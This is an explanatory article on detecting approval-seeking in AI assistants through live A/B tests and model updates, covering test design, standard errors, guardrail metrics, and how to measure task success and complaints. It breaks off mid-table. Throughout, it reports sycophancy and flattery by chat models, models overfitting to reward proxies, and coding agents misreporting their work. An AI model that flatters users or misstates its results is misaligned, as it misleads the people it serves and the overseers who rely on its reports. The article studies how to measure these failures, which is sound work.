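# Live A/B tests and model version changes as tests for approval-seeking in AI assistants

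## What approval-seeking is and how companies test models on live users

Approval-seeking in an AI assistant is behavior that raises users' immediate approval without making the assistant correspondingly more useful to them. AI assistants are chat programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok. The companies that run them continually collect approval signals, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, a heart, or a click on the better of two answers. An assistant can get a thumbs-up by solving the user's problem, but also by praising the question or telling someone with a bad business plan that the plan is good, and the company's logs record it the same way in each case.

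Companies change their models often, and each change is a chance to distinguish approval-seeking from usefulness. Before a release, they usually try the new model on some of their users and compare it with the old one, then switch everyone over. If the new model gets more thumbs-up but its users later finish fewer tasks, complain more or stop using it, something other than usefulness probably earned the approval.

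### Sycophancy and warmth

The most studied form of approval-seeking is sycophancy, which means seeking approval through flattery, or through agreement or validation that the facts do not warrant. Researchers have not used the word consistently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviews the definitions and finds that researchers share a concern that training may lead models to put users' approval ahead of accuracy, but agree on little else.

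*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) has the clearest definitions. A user makes a claim that the researchers can check, and the model's agreement is sycophantic if the claim is false and genuine if it is true. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user ("You are brilliant"), whether or not the claim is right. The paper counts a case only when the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question, which excludes cases where the model didn't know the answer. A model can agree without praising, or praise without agreeing, as *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out. Most of the excessive praise in that study was for things users had produced or decided, and an evaluation that only counts agreement with false claims would miss it.

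Approval-seeking doesn't require intent. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts the human flatterer, who wants something, with a model whose agreeableness comes from its training data and objectives. The difference seems to matter less to the person being flattered. In studies the paper cites, flattery from a computer raised people's mood and their ratings even when they recognized it as insincere, so a user may give a thumbs-up despite recognizing the flattery.

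Warmth is harder to classify as approval-seeking. Someone who writes that her cat has died wants comfort, so her approval of a kind reply reflects a real benefit. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, allows the assistant to acknowledge a user's view or empathize with the reasons for it, but not to change its own position solely to agree (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimized for users' well-being, argues that training tends to blur this distinction because, when the people who label training data reward affirmation, the model learns to treat supporting a frightened user and supporting the user's beliefs as the same thing.

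Anthropic says it wants Claude to be like a friend who speaks frankly and from genuine care, and it has tried to measure how often Claude falls short. In a study that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held steady when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. People want warmth on these two subjects, and there is seldom a correct answer to check the reply against, so the two higher figures depend heavily on the classifier's judgment.

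### How reactions become a reward

A language model learns first from a large body of text, then from examples of good answers, and then through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in reinforcement learning the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. These signals may measure correctness, safety, or whether users like the answer. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behavior.

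Real users cannot react to every response that a model writes in training, so engineers build other models that predict the reaction. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger:

1. Meta logs what users do after a reply. They may add a thumbs-up or a love emoji, or carry on the conversation within ten minutes.
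2. For each kind of reaction, engineers train a classifier that takes a conversation and a reply and returns the probability of that reaction.
3. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies. From their choices a preference model learns a score *r* for each reply, such that reply A beats reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance; a lead of one point means about 73%.
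4. The chat model writes several candidate replies to real users' messages, and the engineers keep the highest-scoring ones as training examples. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model further toward high scores.

Meta gave the annotators' preferences most of the weight because live reactions were noisy. It ended up using only two of the user signals, the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted continuation, and only to select training examples.

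A predicted reaction is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. Truth and usefulness affect training only to the extent that people reacted to them. If flattering replies get more thumbs-up than equally useful plain ones, the classifier learns to predict higher approval for flattery, and training on those predictions pushes the model to flatter.

Hard optimization can also make predicted approval a poor guide to what users do. Nie and colleagues report that the preference model scored version 12 of Meta's chat model above its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50–65% for versions that went on to do well. In the live test, the number of days on which people used the product barely changed (+0.05%), and the amount of use among those who used it fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the preference model, and now treats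 a win rate above 65% as a warning. The result is good evidence that predicted approval and live behavior can differ, but it isn't evidence about flattery, because both the win rate and the usage figures measure appeal.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human preferences favor sycophancy less strongly than is usually assumed. The paper uses three public datasets in which people chose between answers. It measures how often the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common result was that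 both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

The averages hide a large difference in one category, though. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. An assistant's users react to their own conversations, so they probably resemble the Arena's voters more than they resemble annotators with instructions.

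Companies can also train a model with a reward that is lowered for sycophancy. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a language model that judges how severe an undesirable behavior is and lowers the reward accordingly.

### The path of an update

In May 2025, OpenAI described the checks it runs on a candidate model after training. The company first tests the model offline on prepared prompts in mathematics, coding and general chat, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff then talk with the model to catch what the automated scores miss. Safety evaluations run alongside these checks and can block a launch.

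OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a step the company has since added. OpenAI takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts how often undesired behavior appears. When it later compared the predicted rates with real traffic, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. The method gives a good preview of what a model will write, but it cannot show how users will respond, because no user sees the new replies.

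OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of live users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Meta typically put 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old, and measured the results over one week. Traffic is scarce even at large companies, and teams compete for it. Practitioners interviewed for *AgentA/B* (2025) named this and slow feedback among their main difficulties.

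A live test can measure the model's behavior as well as the users'. In early tests of GPT-5, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline score had fallen about 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, so the two methods gave similar results in this case.

Companies then release a model that passes to all users, often in stages, while staff monitor usage and feedback for problems. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" from November 1 to 14, 2025, in which preliminary versions handled a growing share of live traffic before the public announcement.

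### Random assignment and version changes

An A/B test randomly divides users into groups, called arms, gives each arm a different version of a live product, and compares the outcomes. Heavy users, lonely users, programmers and people about to cancel their subscriptions are equally likely to land in the new model's arm, so before the test begins the arms differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody has recorded. These chance differences shrink as the arms grow, and statisticians can calculate how large they could plausibly be. If the arms later differ by more than that, they can conclude that the model caused the difference.

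This protection is easy to lose. After its failed April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI announced plans for an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to try a model early. These volunteers can report problems, but comparing their retention (the share of users still active a stated number of days later) with everyone else's would mostly compare enthusiasts with ordinary users. Meta's measure of how much people used the product has a subtler version of this problem, because it leaves out users who did not use the product at all during the week, and the new model may affect who those users are.

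A version change does not assign users to models at random. On October 3, 2025, for example, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). If complaints fell over the following month, the new model might be the cause, but so might a change in the news, a new feature, or the departure of the angriest users in September. At best, a version change is a natural experiment, meaning a change that was not made for research but exposes comparable groups to different conditions. When a switch reaches everyone on the same day, it does not create those groups, and an analyst has to find similar users who were not affected.

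A gradual rollout amounts to an A/B test if the company picks the first users at random, but not if it goes app by app or country by country. xAI gave some users early builds of Grok 4.1 in the first days of November, but it didn't say in its announcement how it picked them.

### The hypothesis and the four patterns

These comparisons can test whether a new model raises approval signals but lowers a later outcome, such as retention, task success or freedom from complaints. OpenAI's diagnosis of its April 2025 update suggests this pattern, since the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

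Grok 4.1 fits half of the pattern. During the silent rollout, blind comparisons on live traffic favored it over the previous model 64.78% of the time. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports sycophancy rates of 0.19 and 0.23 for its two configurations, against 0.07 for Grok 4, on an offline test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The card's text says that training reduced sycophancy, which may be true relative to an earlier checkpoint, but its table shows an increase for the released models. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that empathy scores rose at the same time. No data on later outcomes for users is publicly available, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether they ended up worse off.

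With both measurements in hand, four combinations are possible. In the table "up" always means better, so fewer complaints count as up.

| Approval | Later outcome | First reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Approval-seeking: the model pleases more and helps less | The model solves problems faster, so users need to return less often |
| Up | Up | A better model, and users notice | Flattery that also brings people back |
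| Down | Up | A more useful model that pleases less, perhaps because it corrects users | Poor answers that take more messages to fix, where the later outcome is amount of use |
| Down | Down | A worse model | A franker model, some of whose users leave for a more agreeable rival |

Many real tests will fit none of the rows, because one of the two changes is too small to distinguish from zero.

The second row is the most likely to reassure a company, but it shouldn't do so automatically. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a clean example from outside general-purpose chat. For a month in spring 2026, a property-search assistant showed a random half of its users listings that a language model had reordered. Clicks and scheduled property visits both rose, and the paper takes the increase in visits as a sign of more meaningful action, not just more clicking. That seems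 fair, since few people would take the time to view a home merely because they liked the listing.

Retention in a chat product is much weaker evidence. A user who hears every evening that his theory of physics is brilliant may well keep coming back, and both numbers will rise. The company still has to read the replies, as OpenAI did with its sample from GPT-5, or find a later outcome that flattery cannot easily change, such as whether the code ran.

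## Designing a randomized test that compares approval with later outcomes

Suppose a company has a new chat model that users seem to like, and wants to know before release whether those users will also stay. It runs an A/B test and compares the arms on how often users react to a message with a heart and how many users are still active 28 days after assignment. We use retention as the example, but the same statistics apply to other later outcomes, such as task success and complaints, which are harder to measure.

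### Before the test starts

The company could pick a model at random for each message or for each user. Picking by message yields more data but can't show how each model affects retention, because a user who read replies from both models and then left belongs to neither arm. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018), a guide to methods that Microsoft uses daily, gives the general rule that the unit of randomization can't be finer than the unit on which analysts compute the metric. Retention is computed per user, so the company has to randomize users. A flattering reply early in a conversation also changes how the user reads a plain one later, which is another reason not to randomize by message.

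Each user must then stay on the same model for the whole test, on every device. Companies usually assign each account to an arm by applying a hash function, a fixed formula whose output looks random, to the account number, so the account always gets the same arm. Business customers are an exception because colleagues under one contract must have the same features, according to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021). The company therefore has to randomize whole contracts, and a customer with 5,000 employees counts as one randomized unit.

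The team also writes down its metrics, the length of the test and the result that would justify a release. Chat logs offer many approval signals, and testing several of them raises the chance of a false positive. If the two models are equally good, an analyst who tests four independent signals at the usual 5% level has a 19% chance of finding a "significant" difference in at least one. Checking every day and stopping at the first good result raises the chance of a false positive in the same way. Measuring 28-day retention requires waiting 28 days after the last user enters the test. Even that may be too short. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, by Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, warns that early changes in a metric may not predict the long-term effect.

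### The estimate and its error

For each outcome, the estimated effect of the new model is the difference between the two arms' averages:

D = (average in the new model's arm) − (average in the old model's arm)

With *n* users per arm, the standard error of D (the typical size of its chance error) is √(s²_new/n + s²_old/n), where s² is the variance among users in each arm. For a yes-or-no outcome such as retention, the variance is p(1−p), where *p* is the share of users who stay. The 95% confidence interval is D ± 1.96 standard errors. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

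With 154,000 users per arm, and retention of 60.0% on the old model and 59.5% on the new, D is −0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18. The confidence interval, −0.85 to −0.15, excludes zero, so the drop is statistically significant, but its true size could be slight, serious or somewhere in between.

Hearts need more care, because the company randomized users but counts reactions by message. Some users leave hearts on everything and most never leave one, so twenty messages from one person carry less information than twenty messages from twenty people. If every user sends *m* messages, the true variance of the average is the variance under independence multiplied by

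1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is called the design effect. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between users. The factor is 1 when ρ = 0, because the messages are then independent, and rises to *m* when ρ = 1, where twenty messages from one user provide no more information than a single message.

Even a small correlation between a user's messages matters. With 20 messages per user and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so an analyst who assumes independence gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.4. A rise in hearts that looks 2.2 standard errors above zero is really about 1.6 above it and isn't significant. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the same warning about sessions. In a chatbot test at Meta, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues assigned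 users at random but calculated the error as if each prompt were an independent trial, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

Real users don't all send the same number of messages, and the simple formula assumes that they do. Deng and colleagues instead treat hearts per message as a ratio of two averages over users, hearts per user (S) and messages per user (N). With K users in an arm, the variance of the ratio is approximately

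(1 / Kμ_N²) × [σ_S² − 2(μ_S/μ_N)σ_SN + (μ_S/μ_N)²σ_N²]

where μ stands for a mean, σ² for a variance and σ_SN for the covariance of the two counts. The calculation needs only per-user totals. In a simulation with 1,000 clusters, which one can think of as users, the naive standard error was 0.00522 when the true one was 0.00895. The ratio formula gave 0.00908.

An analyst can also compute a heart rate for each user and average the rates. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) prefer this in *A Dirty Dozen*, a catalog of misread experiments at Microsoft, because it is usually more sensitive and a few extreme users can't dominate it. But it measures something different from the average over all messages. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, where the heaviest users also clicked most, the average over all observations was 0.667, whereas weighting every user equally would have given just under 0.5.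 In a chat product, the average over all messages mostly reflects heavy users, who may be the people most attached to the assistant. The team should decide beforehand which average it wants.

### How many users the test needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Companies commonly plan for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. To reach both, the true difference *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to count as significant, plus 0.84 so that four tests in five clear that bar. Since the standard error is about √(2p(1−p)/n), solving for *n* gives 15.7 × p(1−p)/d², which practitioners round to

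n per arm = 16p(1−p)/d²

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of users.

| Outcome | Baseline | Change to detect | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 60% | 0.5 points | about 154,000 users |
| Retention | 60% | 0.1 points | about 3.8 million users |
| Heart on a message | 0.1% | 10% relative rise (0.01 points) | about 1.6 million independent messages |

If each person sends 20 messages during the test and the design effect is 1.95, the last row works out to about 3.1 million actual messages, or 156,000 users, per arm. A test of about that size can detect a 10% rise in hearts or a half-point fall in retention. If the true fall is 0.1 points, though, the test will show a significant drop only about 8% of the time, and in a product with 100 million users, 0.1 points is 100,000 people. The typical result of such a test would be a rise in hearts with no significant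 change in retention, which a team in a hurry could easily mistake for good news.

Hearts are an imprecise measure, and a test can detect changes in them more easily than changes in retention only because hearts can change by a much larger percentage. According to the formula in Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016), the sample needed is proportional to c²/f², where *c* is the standard deviation divided by the mean and *f* is the relative change. For hearts at 0.1%, c² is 999; for retention at 60%, it is 0.67. To detect the same relative change, a company would therefore need about 1,500 times as many observations of hearts as of retention. But a 10% fall in retention, from 60% to 54%, would be a disaster obvious without statistics, while a warmer tone might plausibly raise hearts by 10%.

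To detect a small fall in retention, the company mostly needs more users rather than a longer test. Extra weeks bring more messages from the same people, and Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues point out that for many count metrics the confidence interval does not shrink as the experiment goes on.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Even with enough users and a correct standard error, the approval rate can be a poor measure of approval. At the 0.1% rate that Han and colleagues report for Meta's chatbot, 1.6 million messages produce 1,600 hearts, and a 10% rise adds 160. The decision then depends on the few people who leave hearts, and people who find praise tiresome probably leave no feedback.

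A new model can also change who leaves a rating. Suppose 60 people rate the old model, 40 with a thumbs-up and 20 with a thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 67%. In a similar group using the new model, ten of the 20 unhappy people are so irritated that they close the app without rating it. The approval rate is now 40 out of 50, or 80%, though nobody is happier. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it balances the groups before people decide whether to rate.

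Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues describe a similar trap in the opposite direction on Microsoft's MSN home page. After the team moved a block of links higher up the page, clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its click-through rate fell by 40% because the number of times it was displayed rose by 200%. Revenue increased, and the team judged the change a success. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the top and bottom of a ratio alongside the ratio.

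A chatbot test should report heart reactions and messages per assigned user, including users who never react. Hearts per message can mislead even when the model is better. If a user leaves one heart at the end of a conversation, a model that solves the problem in five messages instead of ten doubles hearts per message without pleasing anyone more, while hearts per user stay the same.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that retention falls from 60% to 50% among the 2% of users who come to the assistant in distress, and rises by 0.1 points among everyone else. Overall retention falls by about 0.1 points, which takes 3.8 million users per arm to detect. Under the same rule, detecting the drop within the distressed group takes only 384 people per arm, and a test with about 19,000 users per arm would include that many. The approval rate may not reveal the harm, since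 people harmed by flattery can be among those who leave hearts.

The difficulty is choosing which groups of users to examine. The team has to specify the groups before the test begins and define them by users' earlier behavior. If it instead selects people who had emotional conversations during the test, the new model may have caused some of those conversations, and the people selected from each arm are no longer comparable. Examining more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm.

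### Checking the split

Before looking at any result, the analyst counts the users in each arm. If the company planned an even split and the logs contain 154,000 users in one arm and 152,000 in the other (50.3% and 49.7%), something has probably removed users from one arm or added them to the other, even with a gap this small. A chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with the planned ones, shows that chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 10,000.

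A test has a sample ratio mismatch when the split of users between its arms differs from the planned split by more than chance would plausibly explain. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, the textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, has a chapter on the problem, and *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* ranks it among the most useful signs of bad data. Microsoft checks for a mismatch, using a threshold of p < 0.0005, and experimenters cannot see their results until the test passes. About 6% of the company's tests failed this check, according to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*.

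The users missing from the data are often those the change affected most. Microsoft describes an MSN test that increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some users clicked so much in the new version that the bot filter classified them as bots and removed them from the data. Once the team fixed the filter, the result reversed. A chat model that sharply increases some people's use could trigger the same error, which would remove the users in whom approval-seeking might be clearest.

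Even when the overall count is correct, there can be mismatches inside a metric. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues recommend checking each metric's denominator as well. An analyst who sees fewer messages in one arm should therefore find out why before comparing hearts per message.

### Guardrails and the verdict

Retention is a guardrail metric in this test. The company may not expect the new model to improve it, but a large enough fall should block the release. Many teams check guardrails by looking for a statistically significant drop and proceed if they don't find one. This is a poor safeguard with small samples, because the less data a team collects, the less likely it is to detect a real drop of any given size.

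A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. The team first sets a margin, the largest fall it would tolerate, and then assumes that retention has fallen by at least that much until the data rule it out. In practice, the whole confidence interval has to lie above minus the margin. With a margin of 0.5 points:

| 95% interval for the change in retention | Significant drop? | Drop of 0.5 points ruled out? | Reading |
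|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 to −0.15 | Yes | No | Retention fell, perhaps badly |
| −0.55 to +0.15 | No | No | Undecided |
| −0.25 to +0.15 | No | Yes | Any fall is within the margin |
| −0.30 to −0.10 | Yes | Yes | A real fall, but within the margin |

A team that only looks for significant drops would release the model in both the second and third rows. A team using the non-inferiority rule would have to run a larger test before releasing the model in the second row. The sample-size rule still applies, with the margin in place of *d*. If the new model truly leaves retention unchanged, the company needs about 154,000 users per arm for an 80% chance of showing that any fall is smaller than 0.5 points.

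The team has to set the margin by judgment, not statistics, and before seeing which margin the new model would pass. In a product with 100 million users, a half-point margin means accepting the possible loss of 500,000 of them. Losses within the margin can also add up across updates. Ten updates that each lower retention by 0.4 points would all pass individually but lower it by four points in total.

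The fourth row offers some protection against this, if the company also blocks significant drops that are within the margin. Spotify does. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give the company's rule, which recommends a release only if all four conditions hold:

1. At least one success metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
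3. No metric is significantly worse, including the success metrics and guardrails.
4. No check on the quality of the experiment fails, including the check of the split.

In one of their examples, minutes of music are the success metric and minutes of podcasts are the guardrail, so that a change can't succeed merely by moving people from podcasts to music. The share of users whose app crashes is tracked only to detect deterioration.

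When a test uses several metrics, the significance thresholds need adjusting, and the right adjustment depends on the release rule. A significant improvement in one success metric is enough for a release, so each additional success metric increases the chance of releasing a model because of a random result. With four approval signals as success metrics, Spotify's method tests each at a quarter of the usual significance level. Guardrail metrics don't need this correction, because the new model has to pass all of them and adding one cannot make a bad release more likely.

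Requiring a model to pass many guardrails reduces the test's power. If a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or just under 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted risk of missing a good change among the tests. With an overall risk of 20%, one success metric and four guardrails, each test is allowed a 4% risk and so needs 96% power. For the retention test above, this raises the required sample from about 154,000 users per arm to about 264,000.

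To show that approval rose and retention fell, a researcher needs both results to be significant, so each can still be tested at the 5% level. But if each test has 80% power and their errors are independent, the chance of detecting both effects is only 64%. Planning for 90% power on each test raises that chance to at least 80%.

This kind of release rule limits how much an approval-seeking model can reduce retention, but it doesn't require the model to be useful. If hearts are the success metric and retention is a guardrail, a model that flatters more and is otherwise unchanged will pass both tests.

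## Measuring task success and complaints in a live test

The company also has to measure whether users got what they needed, so that it can catch a model that has only become better at flattery. This is much harder to log than a click. Suppose a freelancer tells the assistant that she will deduct her whole rent as a business expense because she works at home two days a week. The assistant calls this smart planning and helps her fill in the form. She thanks it and leaves. The company logs the request as resolved, and she learns of the mistake months later, when the tax office writes to her.

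### Signals in the conversation

The best evidence that a request was resolved is an outcome outside the conversation, because flattery has little influence on it. Examples include code passing tests that the model didn't write and a customer never contacting support about the same fault again.

Most requests leave no such evidence, so analysts look at what the user writes next. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists "Thanks, that solved it" and "I'll try that" among the signs that a chatbot helped. The freelancer could sincerely have written both. A thank-you shows that the user believes the answer, and an approval-seeking model is good at convincing users.

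Counting repeated questions has a similar weakness. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats repeating or rephrasing a request as negative feedback, and a live test could count the users who ask the same thing again within a week. But a flattered user may stop asking because the wrong answer satisfied her, which makes the model look better. Frustrated users stop too. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which classified messages sent to ChatGPT, found that expressions of frustration were among the strongest predictors that a user would not continue. *TRACE* (2026), which describes an automatic detector of dissatisfaction, treats an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of trouble, but people also end sessions abruptly when they have what they need.

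User corrections are more informative, but users are sometimes wrong. One person in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* told ChatGPT it was mistaken because a friend had scored 84 out of 100. An agreeable model changes its answer after one such objection, while a franker model keeps its answer and may receive two more objections. A simple count of corrections therefore favors the agreeable model. Someone has to check a sample to see who was right, and separately count the cases where the model dropped a correct answer.

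Even a careful reader of a user's next message will miss a lot of dissatisfaction. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to identify dissatisfying replies from what the user wrote next, using 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked those replies. Their score is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging would score 17.8%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best methods reached 33%. One detector improved from 20% to 33% when it could also see the user's previous message, which helps with curt replies such as "SHORTER". The dataset is small, but the users' own labels make it more convincing than studies in which outsiders guess how a user felt.

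Users object more readily when they can test the answer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined conversations in which a coding agent had misreported its work. Of 849 follow-up messages from users, 40% expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of 849 messages in a comparison sample. Excluding the users' first challenges to the agent lowers the first figure to 31%. Some of these users had rerun the software and found it still broken. A person who asks whether to forgive her sister can't check the answer that way, so complaints will reveal fewer failures in personal advice than in programming.

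### Surveys sent later

A delayed survey gives the user time to discover whether the answer worked. The company picks a random request from each arm, waits, and asks the user what happened. The right delay depends on the task. A recipe takes a day to test, but a tax form can take a year, and by then few people remember the conversation.

Flattery can distort users' answers to questions about feelings. A user asked "Was the assistant helpful?" may think back to a pleasant exchange and say yes. A compliment is less likely to sway the answer to "Did you send the form, and did anyone ask you to correct it?" That answer will still be misleading if the form contains an error no one has noticed yet.

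The model may affect which users answer a survey. Users who grew fond of the assistant may answer out of loyalty, and disappointed users who have stopped using it may ignore the survey. The team should compare response rates between the arms before it compares the answers. It should also survey both arms in the same way, because a reminder from the company can bring people back and so change retention.

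### Graders who don't know the arm

The company can also have people or language models read conversations and judge whether the assistant met the request. Staff mix conversations from the two arms, remove the model names, and give the graders a written standard. The fairest sample is each user's first request after assignment, since later requests depend on the earlier replies.

Hiding which model gave each response stops graders from favoring the one they hope will win, but they still see the writing style. They may recognize the effusive model, or like it as the user did. One way to avoid this is to grade what the user produced. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a language model scored emails that people had revised with a chatbot's advice. The grader was shown only the email, and wasn't told which version of the chatbot had given the advice or whether the draft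 was the first or the last.

When graders must read the conversation to judge success, their mistakes can shrink the measured difference between two models or reverse it. Suppose that the old model fails on 20% of requests and the new one on 22%, and that the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. The measured failure rates are then 24.0% and 25.4%. The new model still looks worse, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.4, so the company needs more than twice as many conversations to detect it. If the new model's flattery also makes the grader miss more failures, so that it catches only 60% of them, the new model's measured rate falls to 21.0%. The new model then looks three points better than the old one, and a larger sample would make the company more confident in this wrong result.

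Experts with reference material can fix this by rechecking some conversations from each arm and estimating the grader's error rates separately for each. Agreement between graders can't replace this check, because two graders can consistently overlook the same error. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 classify failures in ChatGPT conversations. The two models agreed 86% of the time when they read the transcripts, and 94% when they worked only from a list of signals that language models had tagged beforehand. The higher agreement doesn't show that the second procedure is more accurate.

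### Complaints

Complaints deserve their own metric because they can reveal problems that the team never thought to grade. They arrive through several channels:

- A thumbs-down belongs to a particular reply, so it is easy to assign to an arm, but it seldom explains what went wrong.
- A support ticket usually contains an explanation, though it may concern billing or an outage. Someone who doesn't know the arm should sort out the tickets about the model's answers.
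- A cancellation with a stated reason is a costly act and so a serious signal. It covers only paying users, who may pick "too expensive" from the menu because it is the quickest way out.
- A public post can describe a failure in detail, but the company usually can't tell which arm its author was in.

Few users file complaints, so a test needs many users to detect a change. If one user in 1,000 files a relevant ticket during the test, a company needs about 400,000 users per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise. With the 154,000 per arm that sufficed to detect a half-point fall in retention, it would expect about 154 users to file tickets in one arm and 185 in the other, and would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The team should count users who complained rather than tickets, because one angry customer can file ten.

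A more basic problem is that a complaint requires a failure, a user who notices it, and a decision to say something:

complaints = failures × share noticed × share of those reported

An approval-seeking model can fail more often while making users less likely to notice failures or report them. A user who is told that his chest pain is surely indigestion may feel relieved and see no reason to complain, even if the answer is wrong. Suppose the old model fails 1,000 times, users notice 40% of the failures, and they report 5% of those they notice. The company receives 20 complaints. The new model fails 1,200 times, but it is so reassuring that users notice only 20% of the failures. If they still report 5% of those, complaints fall to 12 even though failures have risen by a fifth.

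Users may notice only a small share of failures even without flattery. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 English-language conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. By these labels, 63% of the conversations contained some failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. One common type was a confident wrong answer that the user accepted. The 79% probably overstates the problem for a live test, because most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object. In longer conversations the figure was 50%. When the researchers had newer models answer some of the old questions, they found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. These were also single-message conversations, so they can't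 show how users would have responded.

Willingness to complain also varies from person to person. A programmer on an expensive plan may report a trivial bug, while a lonely teenager says nothing about a conversation that went badly. Random assignment balances these differences between the arms at the start, but a warmer model may then make some users more reluctant to complain. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a study of an exercise-coaching chatbot, one participant said he had been afraid to rate part of the chatbot's advice badly in case it got mad at him. He is only one person, but the effect he described would make the arm with the warmer model look better.

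Publicity also changes the share of flattering replies that users report. If a newspaper writes about a flattering chatbot, users start to look for flattery and report replies they would have ignored before. In an A/B test, users in both arms see the same news, so the comparison is still partly valid unless they know or guess which model they have. After a full release, there is no second arm to compare with. The complaints that followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o drew attention to a real fault, but nobody could calculate a failure rate from them.

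A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to read them, but a fall is weak evidence that anything improved. Some of the rise may come from users who disliked being contradicted, so whoever reads the complaints should separate those that say the assistant was wrong from those that say it wouldn't agree with the user.

### Studies that measured approval and performance

Three recent experiments compared versions of a chatbot on both what participants thought of it and how participants performed. None was a production test. The researchers recruited and paid the participants and largely chose the conversation topics, so the results are more useful for choosing metrics than for predicting what a company's own users would do.

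Naveed and Fain made four versions of one chatbot by changing the instructions to GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions prioritized the user's comfort to different degrees, and the baseline had no added instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with a randomly assigned version. In the other, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. Mean satisfaction with the discussions was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline.

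| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure (benchmark) | Satisfaction compared with the objective version, adjusted | Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
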